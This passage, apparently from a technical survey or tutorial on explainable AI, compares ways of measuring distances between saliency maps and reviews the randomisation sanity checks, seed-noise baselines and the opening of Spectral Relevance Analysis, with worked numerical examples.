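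In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Participants without maps predicted 62% of its answers on average, and those with Grad-CAM maps predicted 82%. In the second, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, and SmoothGrad raised the average from 75% to 85%. The third used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet classifier often confuses. Participants without maps averaged 60%, and none of the six methods helped. The conspicuity map didn't help significantly in any of the tasks, so the gains in the first two weren't just due to having something extra to look at.

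Deletion scores didn't predict which methods helped, and if anything, the methods with better scores were slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions a classifier uses but not which features of those regions. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier uses the ears' length, shape or colour. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

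Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, ran a similar online experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw three maps for each of 12 ImageNet classes, all made with one of three methods. After seeing each class's maps, they estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class and guessed which of six further images it would get right. With Grad-CAM, the accuracy estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of hiding parts of the image. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. Every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped.

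Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven numerical measures, although Nie and colleagues had found that its maps are largely copies of the image's edges. It had the best deletion score, 0.069 compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM, but the worst insertion score. Within the groups that used guided backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy. For LIME, better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates. These associations are weak evidence about either test because they rest on only 12 classes, but they give no reason to use a good numerical score instead of asking people to make predictions.

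## How to measure the distance between two saliency maps

Researchers have no standard way to measure the distance between two saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how people evaluate explanations, found rank correlations, overlap scores, earth mover's distance and several other measures in use. The distance also depends on how the maps are preprocessed, and its meaning depends on whether they come from different images, networks or saliency methods.

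### Processing the maps

Many methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, give some pixels negative scores. The two-pixel maps (1, −1) and (1, 1) have the same score for the first pixel and opposite scores for the second, so their cosine similarity is (1 − 1) / (√2 × √2) = 0. If we take absolute values, both maps become (1, 1) and the similarity is 1. If we instead set negative scores to zero, it is 0.71.

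The sign matters just as much for real networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced some of a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation dropped to about zero with signed values, but not with absolute values. Signs aren't needed to check whether two maps mark the same pixels, but they are needed to tell whether those pixels count for or against the class. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares classifiers' maps with maps of where people look. Gaze maps have no negative values, so the study discards negative evidence and describes this as a deliberate restriction of its hypothesis.

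Normalising puts maps on a common scale, for example by dividing each map by its highest score or making its scores sum to one. This turns (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0) into the same map, even if the pixels in one image have a hundred times more effect than those in the other. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling, from −1 to 1, hides that Integrated Gradients scores add up to a meaningful total. Rescaling a signed map to run from 0 to 1 also moves the zero point. For example, (1, 0, −1) becomes (1, 0.5, 0), so a pixel with no effect gets half the maximum score.

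Pooling replaces each block of pixels with its sum or average, which makes a comparison less sensitive to small shifts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) pools maps to a grid of 16 by 16 regions and ranks the regions. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each region would cover 14 by 14 pixels.

Thresholding keeps only the highest-scoring pixels and treats them all equally. We can keep a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 20%, or every pixel above a fixed score, such as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fixed score, we may keep only a handful of pixels in one map and most of the pixels in another.

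### The measures and what they ignore

Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the scores that two maps give to pixel i. The Euclidean distance is

√Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

This distance depends on the scale of the scores, so a value means little unless the reader knows that scale. *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) used a squared version to compare LIME maps of photographs with LIME maps of distorted copies. The average was 1,181 with LIME's usual settings, but a reader can't tell from that number alone whether the maps were similar.

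The cosine distance ignores overall scale:

1 − Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If we scale both maps so that their squared scores sum to one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two measures rank pairs of maps in the same order.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's average, so it also ignores a constant added to every pixel. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) prefers correlation to cosine because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, which makes their cosine similarity close to zero. But the Pearson correlation of random maps is also close to zero, and that isn't necessarily a fault when the maps are unrelated. A different problem is that cosine similarity can be high for unrelated maps when all the scores are positive. If every pixel is a random number between 0 and 1, two unrelated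 maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.

Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks and then computes the Pearson correlation, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The maps (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0) and (0.02, 0.03, 0.95, 0) have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.82. Spearman also gives the order of the least salient pixels as much weight as the order of the most salient ones. If most pixels have scores close to zero, noise in their order can lower the correlation even when the maps agree on the few most salient pixels.

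Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares the maps' averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σₐᵦ:

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results, so SSIM is sensitive to local patterns but doesn't measure how far a pattern has moved once it is outside the window. A window that is blank in both maps scores 1, the maximum. If nine tenths of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest score 0, the average is 0.9, even though the maps have no similarity in any window where either one marks something.

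Intersection over union, or IoU, compares thresholded maps. It divides the number of pixels kept in both maps by the number kept in at least one, and ignores differences in score among the kept pixels. Its value for unrelated maps depends on the threshold. If two maps each keep a random 20% of the pixels, they share about 4% and together cover 36%, so their IoU is 0.11. If each keeps a random 80%, their IoU is 0.67.

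Earth mover's distance treats each map as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

minimum of Σ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

Here fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compared eight measures for maps of where people look, and the earth mover's distance was the only one that grew with the distance between marked places. It ignores what the image shows at those places. The saliency scores can't be negative, and the two maps' totals must match unless the formula includes a penalty for the difference, as it does in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023). Comparing two maps of 224 by 224 pixels involves about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so it makes sense to pool the maps first.

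Earth mover's distance can also be computed without using pixel positions. *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (2025) applies it to the distribution of saliency values. Shuffling all the pixels in a map leaves that distribution unchanged.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds two pictures to a trained network and compares the network's feature maps. Its designers fitted it to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Heat maps look very different from photographs, and the choice of colours could change the result. LPIPS also does not account for what the scores mean, so at best it measures whether two maps look alike to a person.

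### A worked example

Three new maps for an image with four pixels in a row are A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0) and C = (0, 0, 0, 1). B marks the pixel next to A's, and C marks the one at the far end.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cosine distance | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| SSIM, with one window and negligible constants | −0.33 | −0.33 |
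| IoU of the top pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 1 | 3 |
| Earth mover's distance between values | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine distance after pooling in pairs | 0 | 1 |

Most of the measures give the same distance for a shift of one pixel as for a shift of three. Earth mover's distance over pixel positions puts B one step from A and C three steps from A. Summing neighbouring pairs of pixels turns both A and B into (1, 0) and C into (0, 1), so A and B become identical.

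Pooling helps only if the marked pixels fall in the same block. The map (0, 0, 1, 0) is also one pixel away from B, but pooling turns it into (0, 1), which is as far from the pooled B as possible by cosine distance. Moving the grid by one pixel would put these two marked pixels in the same block and reverse the result.

### One image and two networks

When two networks classify the same image, each position in their maps refers to the same part of the picture, so we can compare the maps pixel by pixel. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) shows that the choice of measure still matters. The researchers trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, a second stage of training that adjusts more of the weights. They used 2,430 images that all three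 networks classified correctly at both stages. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM that weight the gradients differently. To compute the IoU, they scaled the maps to a range of 0 to 1 and kept pixels above 0.2.

| Method | Network | IoU | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
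| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise that InceptionV3's maps changed least under LayerCAM and DenseNet201's changed least under Grad-CAM++. They conclude that one saliency method is not enough to call a network's explanations stable. But the choice of measure matters even more here, because under both methods Pearson correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order from IoU. This may be because a threshold of 0.2 keeps much of the image when a map is diffuse, so two masks overlap heavily even if the scores inside them are unrelated. The results also vary a lot between images, with standard deviations of up to 0.47 for the correlations.

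*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared networks with copies whose weights were stored at lower precision to save memory, and its results also depended on the saliency method and the measure. For EfficientNet-B0 and its 8-bit copy, the average Pearson correlation was 0.67 between Grad-CAM maps and 0.23 between LIME maps. The IoU of the top 20% of pixels in the LIME maps was 0.14, barely above the 0.11 expected by chance. For DenseNet161, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99.

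To interpret such figures, we need to know how much maps differ between networks that ought to be equivalent. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore trained ten versions of each architecture, with different random starting points and data splits. For each image, they measured how similar an architecture's ten maps were, then averaged the maps before comparing architectures. Averaging reduces differences due to chance in training, so the weak agreement they found between architectures is less likely to be noise.

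### One network and two images

Xuan, Zhang and colleagues built a tool (*VAC-CNN*, 2021) that lets users compare several networks on one image or inspect one network on images of different classes. Maps are much harder to compare in the second case, because the same position in two photographs can show different things.

Three horse photographs are again divided into quarters. In the first, the classifier relies on a horse in the upper left, so a faithful map is (1, 0, 0, 0). In the second, it relies on a horse in the upper right, so the map is (0, 1, 0, 0). In the third, it relies on a source tag in the upper left instead of the horse, so the map is again (1, 0, 0, 0). By cosine distance, the first two maps are as far apart as possible, although both decisions are based on a horse, while the first and third are identical. All three maps are faithful, but the distance measures where the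 classifier's evidence is in each photograph instead of what that evidence is.

Earth mover's distance doesn't solve this problem. It can reduce the distance between the two horse maps if the horses are near each other, but the distance between the horse map and the tag map remains zero. Pooling doesn't help either, unless the blocks are so large that they also hide the difference between horse and tag. The same problem can affect methods that group images by the similarity of their maps, such as the spectral clustering in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020).

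Comparing positions works if the cue is always in the same place. A tag that is always in the lower left corner gives similar maps across many photographs, even if the horses are in different places. The comparison could easily miss a shortcut that changes position, such as a saddle.

Pixel-by-pixel comparison also works for two versions of one photograph, as in the study by Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez. They used LIME, which scores segments of an image. Because distortion can change the segments, they gave each pixel its segment's score and compared the pixel scores. They used only pairs for which the network's two most likely classes were the same in both versions. If a distortion moves or bends the object, as some of theirs did, the pixels no longer line up exactly.

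For unrelated photographs, we can compare the content of the highlighted regions instead of their positions. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) cuts out the image segments that most influenced two flower classifiers and groups them by appearance. One classifier had learned from sunflower pictures with watermarks, and for that classifier the watermark segments often had higher influence scores than parts of the sunflowers. *AttributionScanner* (2024) weights a network's internal features by their saliency to compare images by the features in the highlighted regions.

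These approaches can give a small distance between two maps that highlight tags in different corners, but they also require choosing how to judge whether two regions have similar content. If a network's features are used to compare the regions, the distance depends on what those features represent. If the network represents horses and ponies almost identically, the distance between a map that highlights a horse and one that highlights a pony would be small, even if a person wanted to distinguish them.

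### One network and image under two methods

Two methods can give different maps for the same image, network and class. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements. All but one said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, so they judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. The researchers turned these criteria into measures, such as the share of top features that two methods have in common.

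Krishna and colleagues then compared methods using a ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that also hides parts of the image, was 0.90 on large segments. Between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, it was 0.001 on single pixels. They suggest that disagreement may depend on whether the maps score segments or pixels. But the two comparisons also used different methods, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the size of the regions.

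We should expect gradient methods to disagree somewhat, because they measure different things. For the earlier two-pixel classifier at (2, 1), the plain gradient map (0, 0.5) and the Integrated Gradients map (1, 0.5) have a rank correlation of −1, although both are correct. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split in data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

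In *Challenging the Black Box* (2024), Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues trained modern convolutional networks to identify nine kinds of wood from microscope images and seven fertiliser treatments from drone photographs of crops. Maps from different methods had low agreement, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.17 for wood and 0.10 for fertiliser. The highest correlation for wood was just over 0.40, between Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM, which both use the network's late feature maps.

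The same study also measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical maps to 1. The averages were only 0.05 and 0.06, but these low values don't show that the maps were nearly identical. In the study's version of the measure, a pixel that scores 0 in one map and 0.1 in the other contributes 0.05, so maps that are mostly close to zero have a low divergence even if their bright spots are in different places. The correlations are therefore more informative here.

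The choice of threshold can also affect how widespread a disagreement looks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria classifiers, maps where saliency methods disagree and flags pixels where the disagreement exceeds a cutoff set relative to the mean. A lower cutoff flags more pixels, in finer and more scattered regions, while a higher one leaves only the strongest disagreements.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because each method defines importance through its own choices, such as the baseline. This explains the two-pixel example well, but a map can also be wrong. Grad-CAM can highlight regions that a network can't use, and those regions don't affect the output however importance is defined.

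Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their maps are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to a network's training objective, so developers can increase it deliberately. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, guided backpropagation and gradient times input can both reproduce edges from the photograph, so their maps may be similar even where those edges have little to do with the classifier's decision.

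## Comparing maps from trained and randomised networks

The best-known use of map distance as evidence is a pair of tests that Adebayo and colleagues devised to check whether saliency methods respond to what a network has learned. A map's appearance can't show this, because an edge detector, which uses no network, can outline a bird in a way that looks very much like some saliency maps. The tests measure how much a method's map changes when the network loses what it learned.

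### The two tests

The model parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researcher randomises the output layer and computes a new map, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. If the map hardly changes even when all the weights are random, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

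A linear classifier with the logit 3x₁ + x₂ has the input gradient (3, 1). Replacing its weights with the random values 0.2 and −0.5 changes the gradient to (0.2, −0.5), so the gradient method passes the randomisation test. An edge detector would fail because it doesn't use the weights and would give the same map both times.

In the data randomisation test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps were the same as those from a network trained on the real diagnoses, they couldn't be explaining how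 the scans relate to the diagnoses.

In the main experiments, the researchers randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST. They compared maps by Spearman correlation, with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet they added SSIM and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

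### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the input gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The maps from the two failing methods stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. For one X-ray from a children's bone-age dataset, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with entirely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed its maps of handwritten digits, but the maps still marked most of the digit.

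Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The bird's outline remained visible after several randomisation steps, and the rank correlation stayed high unless the researchers kept the signs of the attributions.

An untrained network can produce a recognisable map because convolution itself responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In one dimension, a filter with the arbitrary weights (2, −1) sliding along the pixels (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5) gives 1, 1, −3, 5 and 5, and the ReLU sets the third value to zero. The gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels is then (2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1). Leaving aside the two end pixels, which fewer filter positions cover, the gradient is 1 everywhere except at the two pixels beside the edge, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

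The architecture can make a saliency map slightly useful even when the network's weights are random. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a completely randomised ResNet34 did a little better on the deletion test than maps of pure noise.

### How the measure affects the verdict

Sundararajan and Taly, who had both helped design Integrated Gradients, replied to an earlier version of this work in *A Note About* (2018). They objected to the high rank correlations that Integrated Gradients got on handwritten digits. With a black baseline, the method gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on those pixels.

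We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose a share z of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. For large maps, the expected Spearman correlation is

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This gives 0.86 when z is 0.5 and 0.98 when z is 0.8. Two maps that share only the black background would therefore look almost identical by this measure.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test using only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation between the absolute values of the trained and randomised networks' maps dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining similarity to the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's value. When they multiplied digits by two unrelated random vectors, the results had an average correlation of 0.424. The two networks' maps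 were therefore about as similar as two maps with random gradients, so this correlation was not evidence that the method ignores the weights.

The reply doesn't remove the problem for people who look at maps drawn from absolute values, because those pictures stay similar. Sundararajan and Taly blame the way the maps are drawn and agree that visualisation needs more work. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map and makes maps similar regardless of the weights.

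Adebayo and colleagues' ImageNet results also depended on the measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as guided backpropagation's, even though Grad-CAM passed overall and guided backpropagation failed. The measure also mattered in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which ran the test on a vision transformer. The table compares maps for 28 examples before and after full randomisation. If two rankings were unrelated, their top 10% of pixels or patches would overlap by about 0.10.

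| Method | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer's built-in maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE maps seem completely unaffected by randomising the weights when compared by cosine similarity, but the maps before and after are unrelated by the other two measures. Integrated Gradients maps change the most by cosine similarity, yet they have the largest overlap before and after randomisation of the four methods.

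Noise causes the opposite error. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that SSIM is close to zero for two unrelated noise maps, because their covariance is zero on average. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Input gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from noise rather than sensitivity to what the network learned.

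### What a randomised network keeps

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the early layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map must give it a low score both before and after randomisation. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still gave low scores to grass and the surface of a lake.

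Strong signals from the early layers also tend to survive. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another, and each is multiplied by its own random weight, drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If the larger activation's contribution is positive, the smaller one's exceeds it only 6% of the time. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually dominate the output even when the layers above them are randomised.

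Some architectures preserve still more. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. We can write the output approximately as

f(x) = A(x; random weights) + B(x)

where B is the part that travels through the skip connection. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated and the LRP maps barely changed. The maps were right not to change much, because the network's output hadn't changed much either.

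This could explain why the randomisation test and removal tests rank methods differently. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class's probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did much better than the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomisation test. The removal results don't vindicate guided backpropagation, because such tests seem to favour smooth maps. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods that pass.

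### Tasks that make maps look alike

A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a randomised network's map and the correct map for a trained network may both mark it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps may therefore reflect the task rather than a fault in the method. ImageNet photographs could have the same problem, since many show one object in the centre.

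They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something a random network would probably respond to. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the picture from a particular group of classes. It reached 77% accuracy.

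In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient of a trained network both marked the object that determined the label. With a random network, both methods marked the two pictures alike. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test on these tasks, so it must depend at least partly on what a network learns.

Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and didn't report distances, so we can't say how large the effect was. Their result also doesn't make guided backpropagation safe for ordinary photographs, where its map can look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Someone debugging a classifier therefore can't learn much from the map, even if it happens to be correct. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that a test passed by both methods may be too weak to help choose between them.

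### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) examined how the order in which layers are randomised affects the maps. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, randomising only the first or last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance. But the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the earliest layer and moved up. Maps from guided backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, now changed noticeably. The ranking of methods shifted only slightly.

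Hedström and colleagues then proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. They acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it could misrepresent how the method behaves in use.

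Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

(ξ(randomised) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

If a trained network's scores are split equally between two bins, the entropy is 1 bit. If the randomised network's scores are split equally among four, the entropy is 2 bits, and the result is (2 − 1) / 1 = 1. A random network's map is expected to be more disordered. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this test, the reverse of the original finding. No method was consistently best, and Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP sometimes scored slightly below random maps.

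Entropy ignores position, however, so a map whose scores had all moved to other pixels would count as unchanged.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under minor disturbances and reacted to severe ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, one of the new versions scored higher than the original, but the highest score was 0.74 out of 1 and many of the differences were small. The maps from every saliency method they examined changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the methods pass if the test is only whether the weights have any effect.

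Researchers still use the original test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as one diagnostic among several and acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues. One of the paper's own methods, SplitLRP, barely responded to randomisation, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. A configuration that stops at a later layer was more sensitive.

### Why passing is necessary at most

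A map can respond to the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. If we reverse the ranking of any saliency method, so that the pixel with the highest score gets the lowest, the new method marks the least important pixels as the most important. But the Spearman correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps stays the same, because both maps are reversed. The reversed method therefore passes the randomisation test whenever the original does.

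Altering a method can also make it pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times input and LRP by using the gradients of all the logits instead of one, and removing some pixels from the map. These changes may have improved the maps, but passing the checks doesn't establish that they did.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains a second network to make saliency maps from the classifier's internal features. The similarity after randomisation was 0.051, which is a good score, and the paper concludes that the maps depend on the classifier's mechanics rather than on a shortcut such as finding the object. That conclusion is too strong. A second network that simply learned to find the object from those features would probably also fail to find it once the features were scrambled, so its maps would change and it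 would pass the test too.

Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. However, a faithful method could fail them if the trained and randomised networks depend on the same pixels, as they might in a picture with a single object, because its maps of the two networks should then be similar. Failing is strong evidence against a method only if we have reason to think the networks depend on different pixels.

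### What to compare a distance with

The 0.424 that Sundararajan and Taly measured shows that a distance should be compared with the value the same measure gives when the effect in question is absent. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated their measures only against masks of random noise, for which every measure gave nearly zero, and that is too low a reference for maps that share a background or an architecture.

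*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains networks that model the Earth's weather and climate, uses better controls. It compares the trained network's map with the maps of five randomised networks, the randomised networks' maps with one another, and every map with the input. If two randomised networks have similar maps, we should expect some similarity between trained and randomised maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with randomised networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same explanation method to many randomised networks and counts how many of the explanations fit at least as well as the trained network's. Adding 1 to that count and dividing by the number of randomised networks plus 1 gives a p-value. If none of the explanations from 99 randomised networks fits as well, the p-value is 1/100.

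A test of whether two trained networks differ should compare them with networks that differ only in their random seed, not with randomised networks. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained sets of 30 such networks. One set consisted of ResNet18 networks with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, trained on Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 maps and calculated the standard deviation at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the Euclidean length of the average map divided by that of the standard-deviation map.

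We can convert this ratio into a typical distance. Treat each network's map as the average map plus independent noise. The noise cancels on average when we multiply two maps together, but it adds to the length of each. The cosine distance between two networks' maps is therefore roughly

1 / (1 + ratio²)

The table gives the ratios for ResNet18 on Imagenette and the distances that follow from them.

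| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate cosine distance between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.74 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 0.15 |

Suppose two ResNet18 classifiers, one of them trained on images with source tags, have maps with a cosine distance of 0.5. If these are last-layer Grad-CAM maps, the tags may have made a difference, because the distance is more than three times what is typical between seeds. But for input-gradient maps, 0.5 is less than we would expect from training the same network twice.

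The reference has to match the comparison in other ways too. Woerl and colleagues found that gradients were noisier in deeper networks and less noisy in wider ones, and that the signal-to-noise ratio also varied between images. A researcher would therefore need the distances between many pairs of seeds, not just an average, on the same images and with the same preprocessing, to see how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the one observed. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold, but the averaged map describes what the networks have in common rather than what any one of them does.

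Woerl and colleagues think that maps differ between seeds partly because the networks rely on different features of the same class, so the differences aren't necessarily errors in the maps. Two networks may therefore depend on different regions even when the distance between their maps is within the normal range for seeds. A distance in that range gives no reason to attribute the difference to the source tags, or to anything else besides chance in training.

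When the maps being compared come from one network and two photographs, the seed doesn't vary, so the reference distance must come from elsewhere. One option is to measure the distance between maps for pairs of photographs where an intervention has shown that the classifier uses the same cue.

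## Grouping images by the distance between their saliency maps

The distance between the maps of two photographs means little by itself, but the distances among several hundred maps can form a pattern. If a classifier recognises most horses by their bodies and some by a tag in the corner, the maps should fall into two groups. A researcher can then look at a few pictures from each group instead of inspecting every map. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, for this purpose. However, similar photographs tend to have similar maps whichever network produced them, so the groups may only reflect which photographs look alike.

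### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

SpRAy examines one class at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute a map for every image of the class using LRP, which divides the classifier's output among the pixels. They then shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores in each cell. This gives all the maps the same shape and reduces the effect of small shifts. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave nearly the same groups.

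The next step turns the maps into a graph, in which each map is a point with links to the k maps closest to it:

wᵢⱼ = 1 if map i is among the k nearest neighbours of map j, or j among those of i; otherwise 0

Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 6 for 300 images. The number of links that a map has is its degree, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. If W is the table of links and D is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the graph's Laplacian is

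L = D − W

An example uses six horse photographs, each divided into quarters as before (upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right). In the first three the classifier relies on the horse, and in the other three mostly on a tag in the lower left corner.

| Map | Scores | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2, 3 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1, 3 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) | 1, 2 |
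| 4 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 5, 6 |
| 5 | (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0) | 4, 6 |
| 6 | (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0) | 4, 5 |

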